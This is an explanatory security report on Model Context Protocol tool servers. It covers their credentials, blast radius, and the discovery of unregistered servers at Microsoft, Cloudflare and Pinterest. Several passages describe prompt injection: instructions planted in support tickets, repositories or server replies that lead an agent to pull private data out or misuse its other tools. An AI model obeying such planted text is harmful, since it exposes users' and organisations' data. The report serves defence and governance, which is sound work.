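# Tool servers for AI agents: who owns them and what they can access

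## What a tool server is and whose access it uses

A tool server is a program that offers tools to AI agents and carries out the calls they make. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses and carries out actions, usually by calling tools. A model on its own only produces text, so the agent relies on a tool server to look up a customer record in a database, send an email or delete a file.

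Most tool servers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers previously wrote a separate connector for each pairing of model and data source, so M models and N sources could need M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each side implements the standard once. In July 2026, the project reported on its blog that its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure points to heavy use but is not a count of servers.

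A tool server needs access to the system behind it to do anything useful. Someone grants that access by giving the server a credential (a secret, such as a key or token, that proves identity) or its own account, and the access often covers far more than the tools need.

### One tool call, there and back

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant which software error affected the most customers yesterday. Sentry, a company that collects error reports, holds the data and runs an MCP server on its own platform. This is a remote server, meaning that agents reach it over a network. The official overview from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the path such a call takes.

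1. The application that runs the agent (the "host", in the protocol's vocabulary) creates a client, a component that talks to exactly one server. An application with five servers has five clients.
2. The client requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs that the tool accepts. The application merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue for the model.
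3. The developer types the question. Going by the descriptions, the model picks a tool and writes out a call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, here perhaps a range of dates.
4. The application intercepts the call and routes it through the right client to the server.
5. The server queries Sentry's data, using whatever access it has there, and returns the result.
6. The application adds the result to the conversation. The model reads it, then either answers the developer or makes another call.

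A person might not see a tool call before it runs. The tools section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends that someone always be able to deny a call, but leaves the interface to each application.

A local server exchanges the same messages as a remote one, but the application launches it as a program on the user's machine. They communicate through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives to every program. When a user asks for a summary of a folder of notes on a laptop, for example, the server opens the files directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that the server runs with the same privileges as the application that launched it. This usually means that it can open whatever the user can open unless someone confines it.

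A tool server is called "local" because of where it runs, which reveals little about what it can access. A local server on an intern's laptop may hold a key to the company's production database. Gaire and colleagues repeat a warning that people who confuse local and remote servers misjudge both their privileges and their exposure.

The design keeps servers apart to some extent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers; the application keeps the history and passes on only what a call needs. The application is much less selective about tools. It gets the tool list from the server itself and typically shows all of it to the model. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that whoever admits a server therefore also admits every tool it advertises, including tools its developers add later.

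### Four kinds of authority

Access control can apply at two points along this path. The first is the tool server, where a client may have to show a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this check optional, though the protocol's access rules have been revised several times. The second is the system behind the server, where the server needs its own credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to reuse the token it received from the client. The damage from a takeover depends mostly on the server's own credential, but the standard sets few rules for it. Researchers at Akamai, a cloud and security company, note that the protocol deliberately lets developers decide how a server stores credentials and what privileges it has.

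The simplest arrangement is a static API key, a long string of characters that a service accepts as proof of identity. The service generates the key when an account holder or administrator requests one, and that person copies it into the server's settings. Local servers usually read it from their environment, the set of variables a program receives when it starts, as the Model Context Protocol specifies. A personal access token works the same way but acts as the person who created it, with all or a chosen part of that person's permissions. Many API keys have no end date, while personal access tokens often have one, which the creator may set months ahead. The account holder can revoke either kind, and an administrator of the service usually can too. People hesitate to revoke a key because doing so breaks every program that uses it, and often nobody has a list of those programs.

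OAuth is the standard behind the screen where a user allows one application to use their account with another. The user signs in at the service's authorization server, sees the scopes (the actions and resources the application wants) and approves them. The authorization server then issues an access token limited to those scopes. Access tokens usually last minutes or hours, and the Model Context Protocol recommends short lifetimes to limit the harm from a leak. The authorization server often also issues a refresh token, which a program can trade for new access tokens without asking the user again, sometimes for months. The user can withdraw the grant in the account's settings, and the service or an administrator can also cancel it. At some services, though, an access token already issued keeps working until it expires. A tool server with many users may store a refresh token for each of them,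 and an attacker who takes over that server gets all the tokens.

A cloud identity is an account that a cloud provider gives to a program instead of a person. Microsoft Azure has managed identities, Google Cloud has service accounts and Amazon Web Services has roles. An administrator creates the identity and attaches permissions to it. The provider then gives the running server temporary tokens, which typically last between an hour and a day, and replaces them as they expire, so nobody has to paste a secret into a settings file. The identity keeps its permissions until an administrator removes them or deletes the account. When everyone who uses a server shares one identity, as can happen with Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, the system behind the server cannot tell them apart. Corgea's *Securing Model Context Protocol (MCP) Servers*, a guide from a security vendor, explains that a user with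 few rights, or a manipulated model, can then reach data that the user could never open directly. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

With on-behalf-of access, the server exchanges the caller's token at the identity provider (the organisation's sign-in service) for a new one that is valid at the system behind the server and carries the caller's permissions. An intern who asks for the salary file is refused, because the file store checks the intern's permissions. The exchange does not break the ban on reusing tokens, because the system behind the server receives a token made for it. The new tokens last about as long as ordinary access tokens. An administrator can stop new ones from being issued by disabling the user or withdrawing the server's right to make the exchange.

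### A misled agent and a captured server

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in data that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent or to any server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) gives the example of a customer who hides instructions to the support team's agent in a support ticket. The attack works because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the fetched data all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell content from commands. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, cites a 2025 case in which a developer's assistant processed malicious text in a public GitHub repository and then pulled data out of private ones.

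Even an agent completely misled by planted text can only call the tools it has been given, with arguments those tools accept. The damage is therefore limited to what the tools can do, but this includes the tools on every server the agent connects to, not only the one that delivered the text. In an example from Errico and colleagues, a product manager's agent has access to a data warehouse, two issue trackers, email and the support system, and an instruction planted in any one of these can extract data from all of them. Removing a tool, or requiring approval before it runs, reduces the possible damage.

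None of this helps if the attacker controls the server, either by exploiting a flaw in it or by having written it. Errico and colleagues consider attackers who publish a malicious server or alter a trusted one after users have installed it. Such an attacker can run code where the server runs, so the list of tools no longer limits them. They can use the server's credentials to access the system behind it directly and do anything those credentials permit. They can also reach whatever else the server's machine exposes, which for a local server can be the user's entire account. A thief who copies only the credential is in much the same position, even without further access to the server.

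A misled agent and a captured server are not always clearly distinct, because a faulty tool can give a caller the server's full permissions. Akamai's researchers examined about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool and in 2026 presented vulnerabilities in three of them, all for database products. The server for Apache Doris, an analytics database, checked the main query but not another input, which let a caller run arbitrary commands on the database without taking over the server. The tool was supposed to allow much less. Apache released a fix in December 2025. These three examples don't establish a failure rate, but they show why a restriction written into a tool is weaker protection than one on the database account that the tool uses. When the tool's check failed, only the account's permissions limited what the caller could do.

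### Blast radius

Blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or delete after compromising one component. For a tool server, it is everything that any of its credentials allows, for as long as they stay valid, plus what the attacker can do through agents that trust the server's output.

One tool server often holds several credentials, and its access is the union of what they allow. A server with a read-only key to a database and a broad token for the mail system can read the database and email its contents out. If one of the credentials opens a store of further secrets, the union also includes whatever those secrets unlock.

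The kinds of authority differ more in how long they last than in what they permit. A stolen static key works until somebody notices and revokes it, while a temporary token copied from a server stops working within hours. But short lifetimes offer little protection while the attacker still has access to the server, because the cloud provider keeps supplying new tokens to whatever is running there.

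The access an attacker could gain through agents is harder to measure. An attacker who controls the server also controls its replies, and can put false data or malicious instructions in them. Any agent that reads those replies might then use its tools from other servers on the attacker's behalf. Gaire and colleagues describe how a single compromised server can affect the agents and services that depend on it in this way. Counting all of these tools gives an upper bound on the attacker's access, since a model may ignore the planted text and a person may refuse the tool call.

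In an invented example, a company runs a tool server for monthly reports. One tool lists the files in a storage bucket (a container for files in the cloud), and the other reads a file from it. The bucket holds 2,000 files. The server runs as a cloud identity, and the administrator who set it up gave that identity read and write access to the whole storage project because that was quicker. The project has 40 buckets of 2,000 files each. Six agents use the server, and one of them can also send company email.

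An agent that follows instructions planted in a report can read 2,000 files through this server but can't change them, because the server's tools offer no way to write. An attacker who takes over the server itself can read, overwrite and delete 80,000 files, and can also try to steer the agent that sends email. If the company takes three days to notice and shut the server down, the attacker has access for those three days, plus up to another hour with a copied token that is valid for one hour.

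The administrator could limit the server's identity to read access on the one bucket, so that a takeover exposes the same 2,000 files as a misled agent does. The company could instead move to on-behalf-of access, and a takeover would then expose only what the employees who use the server can open. If four employees use it during the three days and each can open three buckets, the attacker can reach at most twelve buckets, with each employee's own rights. Neither change affects the danger to the agent with the email tool, which comes from the server's replies.

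### What an inventory has to record

An organisation needs a few facts about a real server to work out these numbers for it. It can keep those facts in an inventory, which is its record of the tool servers in use, and seven fields are enough. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

| Field | What to record | Report server (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Name, version, source and tools | report-reader 1.4, in-house, two tools |
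| Connecting agents | Each agent that calls it, with that agent's other tools | Six, one with an email tool |
| Owner | The team or person who answers for the server, its permissions and its repair | Finance data team |
| Host | The machine or cloud service where it runs | Container in the production cloud account |
| Identity | Every credential or cloud identity it uses, with issuer and expiry | One service account, no end date |
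| Permissions | What that identity allows, beside what the tools need | Read and write on 40 buckets; needs read on one |
| Last use | Date of the latest call | Yesterday |

In such a record, "host" means the place where the server runs, not the AI application that the protocol calls a host. DZone's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a webinar for software developers, recommends nearly the same list as the first step in securing MCP, and adds data flows.

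Some fields are harder to fill than others. A scan of laptops and networks can find a server and its host. The permissions are in the settings of the cloud provider or the database, which only a person with access there can read. Last use comes from logs, if anyone keeps them, and it matters because a server keeps its permissions even if no agent has called it for half a year. A scan can't identify an owner if the organisation never appointed one.

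A record covers only the servers that someone has found. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, includes shadow servers in its *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks still in beta. These are tool servers in use at an organisation that has neither approved nor recorded them. Such a server may hold a credential as broad as the one in the example, and nobody in charge would know to revoke it.

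## Microsoft: finding the tool servers inside a company

Microsoft has to look for shadow servers among its own staff. Its IT organisation and internal security team try to combine several partial sources of evidence into one inventory. *Protecting AI conversations at Microsoft with Model Context Protocol security and governance*, an article online by February 2026, lists six sources: endpoint telemetry, code repositories and build pipelines, developers' editors, the API gateway, registries and low-code platforms. The list begins "Our goal state is", so it shows where Microsoft intends to look, and some of the sources may not have been feeding the inventory yet.

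### Six sources of evidence

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built and tested a Windows detector that uses endpoint telemetry, the data that security software on a laptop or workstation sends back about the machine. AI applications list their MCP servers in settings files, many of which are in the user's personal folder. The detector scans those files, so it can find a server even while it is switched off. Many applications also read settings from a project's own folder, which the detector does not check. To find running servers, it looks for command lines typical of MCP, and it recognised a standard file-access server in every test run.

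The detector scans once an hour, so it misses a program that starts and stops between scans. It also misses anything inside Windows' built-in Linux environment, which runs as a separate virtual machine. Canale and Soulis tested it on one workstation with artificial agents, so their results show blind spots but not the detection rate across a whole company.

Searching code repositories, where teams store source code, and build pipelines, which automatically test and package that code, can reveal a server before anyone deploys it. Palo Alto Networks' *MCP Servers Are the New Unmanaged API. Start Treating Them That Way* (2026), a post from a cloud security vendor, recommends searching software inventories for the packages that MCP servers depend on. A repository search also finds any project settings files that developers saved there. It misses ready-made servers that people download and run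 without saving anything to the repository, and it can't show which credential a server received.

Developers' editors can report their extensions and the server addresses in their settings. This helps with remote servers, which don't run on the laptop, so a process scan can't find them there. But each editor reports only on itself. Snyk, which sells security scanning, found in *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) that 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments. A company that collects settings from only one of them may miss the servers in another.

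Microsoft wants calls to remote servers to pass through the API gateway. The gateway's logs can show who called which server and when, so they are good evidence of when a server was last used. They don't include direct connections or calls to local servers, which never leave the machine. Registries list the servers that Microsoft has approved. Shadow servers are missing from them by definition, and an entry can remain after its server is gone.

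Low-code platforms let employees assemble agents from ready-made parts with little programming. At Microsoft, administrators can see which connectors (prebuilt links to other systems) are active on these platforms, who owns them, what data they access and how often agents call them. This information is nearly a full inventory record, but it covers only what people build on these platforms.

The list omits cloud resource records, although a server in a cloud account may not appear in any of its six sources. Microsoft's *MCP09*, guidance for Azure customers, describes a scenario in which a data science team sets up a server without authentication for a conference demo and then forgets about it. Three months later an outside researcher finds the server, which holds credentials for internal databases. The guidance advises administrators to search Azure's records for likely MCP servers that lack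 an owner or approval tag, and to set a policy that refuses new deployments without those tags. These measures cover only servers in the cloud account, not those on laptops.

A company can also search from outside, as security researchers do. *Exposed by Design* (2026) gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of website certificates and a search engine for internet-connected machines. It then attempted an MCP handshake with each to confirm what was running there. The same search could find a forgotten demo server on the public internet, but not a server on a private network.

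### Joining the evidence

The six sources measure different things, and their totals can be far apart. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026), a blog post on Microsoft's administration tools, reports that one customer saw 122 MCP connections on the page for Copilot connectors but 5 MCP servers in the Security Dashboard for AI. Trent explains that both numbers can be correct, because the 122 were connectors available to the company's Copilot users, including many of Microsoft's own that are on by default, while the 5 were servers that Microsoft's Defender security software had already detected. Neither list covered every server in the settings files on developers' machines, and Trent advises companies to include every server that appears in any of their sources. These counts come from a customer using Microsoft's commercial tools, so they don't measure Microsoft's own inventory.

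To merge the sources, Microsoft assigns stable identifiers to servers, tools and owners, so findings from a laptop and a repository can go in the same record. Microsoft does not explain how it forms these identifiers. Trent suggests using the web address for a remote server, and the launch command plus the package name or file path for a local one. The file path is probably a weaker choice than the package name, since two developers who keep the same program in different folders would create two entries.

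Microsoft identifies a server's owner through repositories, gateway services and the administrators of low-code environments, and its records include on-call contacts. A downloaded server on a laptop may have none of these. Its code sits in a stranger's public repository, and the only way to trace an owner is through the person who uses the laptop. Pinterest's register names an owner for every server, but a company can do this only for servers it has found. Some servers have no legitimate owner. Shen and colleagues' definition of shadow servers includes those that intruders install to move through a network or copy data out, and they note that MCP does not require servers to be registered. A server that nobody claims may be a sign of a break-in.

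Microsoft then scores each server's exposure to put the riskiest first in the queue. The score draws on the data the server accesses, the scopes it requests, its outbound rules (which outside addresses it may contact) and its change history. Microsoft does not publish how it weights these factors. Outbound rules matter because an attacker who takes over a server has fewer ways to send data out if the server can contact only approved addresses.

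Scopes are a less reliable input because a server that runs on a copied database password requests none, so a score based on scopes alone would rate it too low. The four inputs also leave out the other tools that connected agents can use, and those tools add to the server's blast radius.

Each entry has a last-seen date, and Microsoft retires stale entries over time. A recent date may not mean recent use, because some servers can run unused. Canale and Soulis found two background services of AI applications on their test machine that ran whether or not anyone was using the application. An old date may mean only that the laptop was switched off. Deleting an entry from the inventory leaves the server's credential valid, so someone also has to revoke it. C1's identity-management software scans devices for MCP settings and lets security staff assign each server an owner and withdraw its access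 when it goes stale, according to Help Net Security's *C1 adds shadow AI discovery to its identity governance platform* (2026).

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show why removal matters. If employees add a steady number of unapproved tools each month and a fixed share of the existing ones disappears, the total settles at the number added divided by the share removed. With ten new servers a month, the total settles at 200 if 5% are removed each month and at 100 if 10% are. The model also allows for tools that create other tools without human involvement. If these multiply faster than the organisation removes them, the total grows without limit. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast these tools multiply.

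### What Microsoft had in place

Microsoft says its vetting process is already working. Before a server enters the catalogue, its owner declares what it does, which data it touches, how callers authenticate and where it runs. Reviewers check that the server matches this declaration, that its tokens are short-lived and that its code contains no credentials. They then connect to it as a client would, compare its tool descriptions with the approved ones, test for prompt injection and confirm that destructive actions ask the user first. Microsoft publishes the server only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews, and only if someone is on call for it. The process depends on the owner coming forward, so a shadow server goes unvetted until somebody finds it.

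The article also describes the shared identifiers, the ownership checks and the exposure score in the present tense. But the six sources that feed them are part of a goal state, so it is unclear how much of the company the score covered. Microsoft "recommends" putting every remote server behind the gateway, then says there are no direct calls and no blind spots, which a recommendation cannot guarantee.

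Microsoft had not yet automated its handling of unknown servers, though it planned to. In what it calls the ideal state, the system would detect an unknown server on a laptop, create a partly filled registration record, notify the likely owner, and block direct calls until the server passed an automated review. Microsoft was also still working toward complete logs of tool calls. Elsewhere, however, it says that employees who connect to an unapproved server already receive a prompt to register it. Perhaps some tools showed this prompt while company-wide detection was still missing.

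Microsoft reports that shadow servers decline as the inventory becomes more complete, but it does not say how many servers the catalogue holds, how many unregistered ones its staff have found, or how either number has changed.

### Inspecting outbound traffic

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, looks for shadow servers in the traffic leaving employees' devices. Its *Scaling MCP adoption* (April 2026) describes detection rules for Gateway, its product for inspecting a company's web traffic. One set of rules matches the hostnames of known MCP servers and addresses that begin with "mcp". Another matches typical paths within a web address, and a third searches the body of each request for the names of MCP operations.

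The hostname and path rules miss servers at ordinary addresses and flag unrelated services with "mcp" in their names. The body search is more specific, but it reads only the first 1,024 bytes of a request and only POST requests, according to Cloudflare's tutorial *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs*. The tutorial labels traffic to the company's approved portal, a single managed entrance to many servers, as authorised and the other results as shadow traffic. An administrator still has to review the shadow traffic, since it can include servers that the company would approve, or already has approved, outside the portal.

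In August 2026 Cloudflare added a better signal. Gerstenhaber and Johnson explain in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that Gateway now checks for a header, a labelled line at the start of a web request, that states the MCP version. The July 2026 version of the protocol requires this header on every POST request, so Gateway can recognise a server at an address nobody has listed. Traffic with the header is very likely MCP, but traffic without it may be too, because older clients may leave it out of their first request and protocol versions before June 2025 did not define it.

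Gerstenhaber and Johnson distinguish shadow servers from portal bypass, in which an employee connects directly to an approved server, avoiding the portal's access rules and logs. A traffic rule can block both on a managed device. For portal bypass, the approved server should also refuse any request that doesn't come through the portal. A company can set this up only on servers it runs.

Gateway must decrypt web traffic to read the header, so it cannot inspect connections that the company exempts from decryption. It also misses laptops that connect outside the managed network, and all local servers. Trent describes the same limits in Microsoft's comparable product, Global Secure Access. Gerstenhaber and Johnson suggest adding checks inside the AI application. These can also cover local servers, but a company would have to add them to every application its employees use.

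Cloudflare reduced the problem for its own staff by moving away from local servers, which it came to regard as a security risk. An employee who wants to connect an internal system gets approval from an AI governance team, copies a template and deploys a remote server that blocks write actions by default. A central team runs the platform and can see which servers employees use. Cloudflare sells most of the products it uses in this setup. It does not report in either of its posts how many shadow servers its detection rules found.

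### How many servers companies miss

Most published figures come from companies that sell ways to find or control AI tools, and few of them count MCP servers separately. Stacklok's *Shadow MCP* describes an engineering leader at a large software company who believed the company ran four or five servers, but a discovery script found close to 30. Stacklok sells an MCP registry, and this is one anecdote about an unnamed company.

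Snyk used far more data. It scanned nearly 10,000 developer environments and found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them. Among developers with any servers, the top 1% ran 13 or more. The scan measured how common the servers are, but not how many of them employers already knew about. Canale and Soulis quote a separate Snyk estimate that security programmes detect roughly a third of the AI tools their organisation uses. That estimate comes from customers of Snyk's discovery product, who may have bought it because they suspected gaps, and it covers all AI tools, not just MCP servers.

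SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports a similar claim from Reco, another security vendor. In Reco's customer data, 80% of AI tools, including browser extensions and MCP servers, were "ungoverned", while 79% of ordinary online applications were authorised. A company may know about a tool and still not govern it, so the 80% figure doesn't show how many servers were undiscovered.

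The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, collected 418 survey responses from security and IT staff in January 2026. Of the respondents, 68% reported high confidence in their ability to see the AI agents in their organisation, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, which covered agents, not the servers they use. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey*, a vendor's summary of research by the training organisation SANS, reports that 63% of the security and IT staff surveyed can't see where AI is running or what it exposes.

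This evidence makes it likely that many companies have unrecorded servers, but it doesn't show what share of its servers a typical company misses. To measure that, an independent researcher would need to choose companies for reasons other than their interest in a security product, search each one fully, and compare the results with its inventory.

### One local server, from detection to record

In an invented example, Lena, a developer on a billing team, wants her coding assistant to answer questions about customer orders. She downloads a public package called orders-query, which runs as a local MCP server, and gives it a database password. Three weeks later, an hourly laptop scan finds a running program whose command line looks like that of an MCP server.

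The scan supplies the package name, the laptop, its user and the application that started the program. Orders-query isn't in the settings in Lena's personal folder, so a security analyst searches the company's repositories and finds it in a project settings file that Lena committed. The analyst also finds the server on the laptops of two colleagues who work on the same project. The launch command and package match, so the analyst creates one record with three installations.

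The settings file refers to the password without containing it. Lena says she copied the password from the program that produces the nightly billing report. The database administrator finds that the account can read and change 60 tables, while orders-query only needs to read four. The database logs can't show when the assistant last used the server, because the nightly report runs under the same account, but the assistant's own history gives the date. The billing team's lead agrees to take responsibility for the server.

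| Field | After the first scan | Complete record | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Local program, package orders-query | orders-query 0.9, public package, three tools | Settings file and package |
| Connecting agents | One coding assistant | A coding assistant on each laptop, which can also edit code | The three developers |
| Owner | Unknown | Billing team | Team lead |
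| Host | Lena's laptop | Three laptops | Repository and laptop check |
| Identity | Unknown | The billing report's database account, no end date | Lena |
| Permissions | Unknown | Read and write on 60 tables; needs read on four | Database administrator |
| Last use | Running at the time of the scan | Yesterday | Assistant's history |

Inspecting outbound traffic for MCP would not have found this server, because the assistant communicates with it inside the laptop and the server connects to the database over the database's own protocol.

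Anyone who took over one of the three installations could change all 60 tables until somebody replaced the password. Replacing it without warning would stop the nightly report. The billing team creates a new account that can only read the four tables and expires after 90 days, and moves the three installations to it. It then changes the old password and updates the report to use the new one. Someone who stole the new account's credential could read only those four tables, for at most 90 days. A takeover could still expose the developers' own files. Running local servers in containers with tight limits on file and network access, as Microsoft's rules call for, would reduce that risk.

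## Pinterest: a register that names an owner for every server

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, asks for a server's owner first, whereas Microsoft's inventory starts with existing servers and traces their owners. Pinterest's engineers described their MCP system in March 2026, and Kumili (2026), in *Pinterest Deploys Production-Scale Model Context Protocol Ecosystem for AI Agent Workflows*, covered it a month later for InfoQ, a news site for software developers. ByteByteGo's *How Pinterest Built a Production MCP Ecosystem* explains the parts in more detail, using information the company had made public.

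A team that wants to offer tools to Pinterest's agents writes a server, deploys it to the company's cloud and registers it in a central catalogue, which names the team that owns it. Pinterest counts only registered servers as approved for production. It reviews a server's security when the team first registers it and, if the server handles sensitive data, also sets which business groups may connect.

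Developers can still run local servers for experiments. Pinterest would need the sort of search Microsoft describes to count these servers.

### What people and programs look up

The register has a web page for people and an API for other programs. The web page shows employees whether a server is running, which tools it offers, which team owns it and where to ask for help.

AI applications use the API to find and validate servers and to check whether a user may use a given server. Pinterest's internal chat application, which most employees use daily, offers each person only the tools they may use. Unlike a spreadsheet, the catalogue gives teams a practical reason to register their servers, because their colleagues' software won't find a server that isn't listed.

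The API checks one user's access to one server at a time, so it can't detect when two permitted servers are dangerous together, for example if one reads customers' messages and the other sends email. Amazon's internal registry is meant to catch this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, Amazon sorts servers by whether they read private data, take in untrusted content or communicate externally, and scans agents' configurations for risky combinations.

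### Two layers of authorization

Pinterest's staff use Presto, a database engine, to query the company's data, some of it commercially sensitive. An engineer in the advertising group might ask the internal chat application for last month's revenue.

1. The engineer signs in to the chat application with a company account. The sign-in produces a JSON Web Token, a small signed record of who the engineer is and which groups they belong to. The application attaches it to every later request.
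2. The application asks the register which servers are available and whether this engineer may use the Presto server.
3. The request reaches Envoy, a network proxy that stands in front of every service at Pinterest. Envoy checks the token's signature and expiry date and copies the user's name and groups into the request's headers. It also applies broad rules about which application may reach which server. The production chat application may reach the Presto server, for example, but not servers that are still experiments.
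4. The Presto server compares the engineer's business group with its approved list before it opens a session. Only groups such as Ads, Finance and certain infrastructure teams are on the list.
5. The agent calls a tool, and a rule attached to that tool checks whether this user may call it. In ByteByteGo's example, only Ads engineering may call the tool that returns revenue figures.
6. The server runs the query and returns the result.

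Envoy runs the first layer of checks, and the server runs the second. An employee outside the approved groups can use the same chat application but can't open a session with the Presto server. Pinterest can therefore enable the server in a popular application without showing revenue data to more people.

The two layers check different things, so ByteByteGo is only partly right that if one is misconfigured, the other still catches unauthorised access. Envoy's rules concern applications and servers. If a developer forgets to attach a rule to a new tool, Envoy will pass the call, and the business-group list will stop only people outside the approved groups. Someone in an approved group such as Finance could then use a tool intended for Ads.

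Users don't have to log in to each server separately, although the protocol's own OAuth flow would require it. Pinterest can reuse the session from step 1 because it runs every part of the system itself.

Some calls, such as those from a scheduled job, aren't made on behalf of a person. The calling service then identifies itself with a certificate issued by Pinterest's service mesh, the internal network layer that connects its services, using the SPIFFE standard. Pinterest allows this method only for low-risk, read-only work. The restriction makes sense because the server has no individual's permissions to check and nobody is there to refuse a bad request.

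The restriction may become harder to keep as automated use grows. Snap's *MCP Gateway* reports that by October 2026, service accounts on Snap's comparable system were making roughly 10 million tool calls a week, compared with about 1.6 million by people and Casper, Snap's in-house agent.

Snap also checks the agent's permissions separately from the person's. One of the first servers it tested worked on an engineer's own machine but failed behind the central gateway, because the receiving service was given the server's service account instead of the engineer's identity. Snap now issues a token that names both the original requester and the agent making the call. For restricted tools both must have permission, so neither can gain access through the other's broader rights.

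Neither of Pinterest's layers does much to contain a compromised server. The group and tool checks run inside the Presto server, so an attacker who controls it can skip them. The data the attacker can read then depends on which account the server uses at the database, and ByteByteGo doesn't report whether it uses the user's account or its own. If it uses its own, that account would have to cover the data of every approved group, and a takeover would expose all of it.

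The server also receives its users' tokens, which creates a second risk. If other servers accept the same tokens, an attacker could collect them and use them there until they expire. Envoy's rules might block some of those calls.

### Why many small servers

Pinterest's engineers chose to build a separate server for each subject after debating whether to put every tool on one server. One server queries data through Presto, another helps debug batch jobs in the data-processing system Spark, and a third searches internal documentation.

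One reason for using separate servers was access control. The Presto server needs a strict list of groups, while almost anyone can search the documentation. A single policy for both would have either locked people out of the documentation or given too many people access to the revenue data. The other reason was to save space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Each tool's description takes up part of that window, and a server with fifty tools would fill much of it with descriptions irrelevant to the task.

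Splitting a server into smaller ones can also limit the damage from a mistake or attack, provided that each one gets its own narrow account. Five small servers that share one broad account are no safer than a single large one. Even with narrow accounts, an agent connected to all five can combine their tools, so Pinterest limits where tools appear. For example, its Spark tools appear only in the support chat channels for Airflow, the system that schedules Spark jobs. Pinterest's rules for agents also require a person to approve sensitive or expensive actions before they run.

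The drawback is that every server needs its own deployment, monitoring and owner. Teams complained early on that they had to do days of setup before writing any useful code, so Pinterest built a shared deployment pipeline. A team now defines its tools and the platform handles the rest. The shared code also logs the inputs and outputs of every call, so Pinterest can reliably tell when each server was last used, whereas a company that scans laptops has to guess.

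The official server from GitHub, which hosts software projects, grew in the opposite direction. Errico and colleagues described it in late 2025 as exposing over 90 tools, whose descriptions used more than 46,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads, not access tokens). The tools included some that delete files and workflow logs, as well as harmless ones that read proposed code changes.

That figure probably counts everything the server could offer. By October 2025 GitHub had already cut the default to five groups of tools, and users had to change a setting to get the others (GitHub, 2025). Morrow (2026), the server's lead developer, recalls in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that the server peaked at more than 100 tools, and that agents were by then using GitHub less effectively. Morrow's team first let users choose their own tools, but most people kept the default settings, so the team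 shrank the default, to about 40 tools by April 2026. Roughly 17% of users turned on a read-only mode.

Since January 2026, GitHub (2026) has also hidden tools that need scopes a user's classic personal access token lacks. The scopes are too coarse for this filter to separate reading from acting. GitHub's (2026) documentation for the June 2026 version lists the same scope for the tool that reads workflow runs and the tool that starts them, so the filter shows both or neither. Hiding a tool doesn't narrow the token's scopes, so a thief who copies the token can still use all of them.

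GitHub has less reason than Pinterest to split up its server, though a crowded context window is a problem for both. All of GitHub's tools access one product, which checks the same account's permissions whichever tool makes the call, while Pinterest's servers access systems with very different secrets.

### How much Pinterest uses its servers

Pinterest's servers were handling 66,000 calls a month from 844 monthly users, or about 78 calls per user, according to ByteByteGo. ByteByteGo dates these figures to January 2025, which is probably a mistake, because Anthropic had launched MCP only two months earlier and GitHub didn't release its own server until that April. January 2026 would fit much better with an engineering post published in March 2026.

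Pinterest also estimates that the servers save about 7,000 hours a month, a little over six minutes per call. Each server's owners estimate the minutes saved from light user feedback and a comparison with the earlier manual work. Owners have an interest in a high number, and the total is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

These figures don't measure how well the register works. To show that, Pinterest would have to publish how many servers it has registered, how many unregistered ones it has found and how often its checks refuse a call. It does track the first of these.

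### Official guidance on registers

An up-to-date register is the direct remedy for the shadow servers in OWASP's MCP list. A registered server whose team no longer exists can do just as much harm, although it isn't a shadow server.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced on 1 May. It calls for a trusted registry of authorised agents. It says organisations should compare the registry with the agents actually running and refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that is not in it. The guidance also recommends short-lived credentials and withdrawing permissions as soon as a subtask ends.

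This register lists agents, whereas Pinterest's lists servers. An organisation needs both to trace an incident, the first to find who could have made a call and the second to find what the call could have reached. Pinterest similarly enforces its list by treating unregistered servers as unapproved, but this rule doesn't switch off a server that someone runs on a laptop.

The other American agency, the NSA, issued an information sheet on MCP itself later that month. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns of gaps that organisations must close before they rely on the protocol in security-critical settings. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* highlights weaknesses including poor approval workflows, gaps in how tokens are issued and retired, and limited audit logs. In a large company, different teams usually run approvals, tokens and logs, so a register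 with a single owner field can leave it unclear which team has to fix each weakness.

### Who should own what

Errico and colleagues want central security administrators to approve and host servers, manage their credentials and repeat the full review before every update. This suits their main worry, that employees will install servers they can't judge. But a central team is unlikely to know which of 60 database tables a billing tool needs, or whether a tool that changes records is useful.

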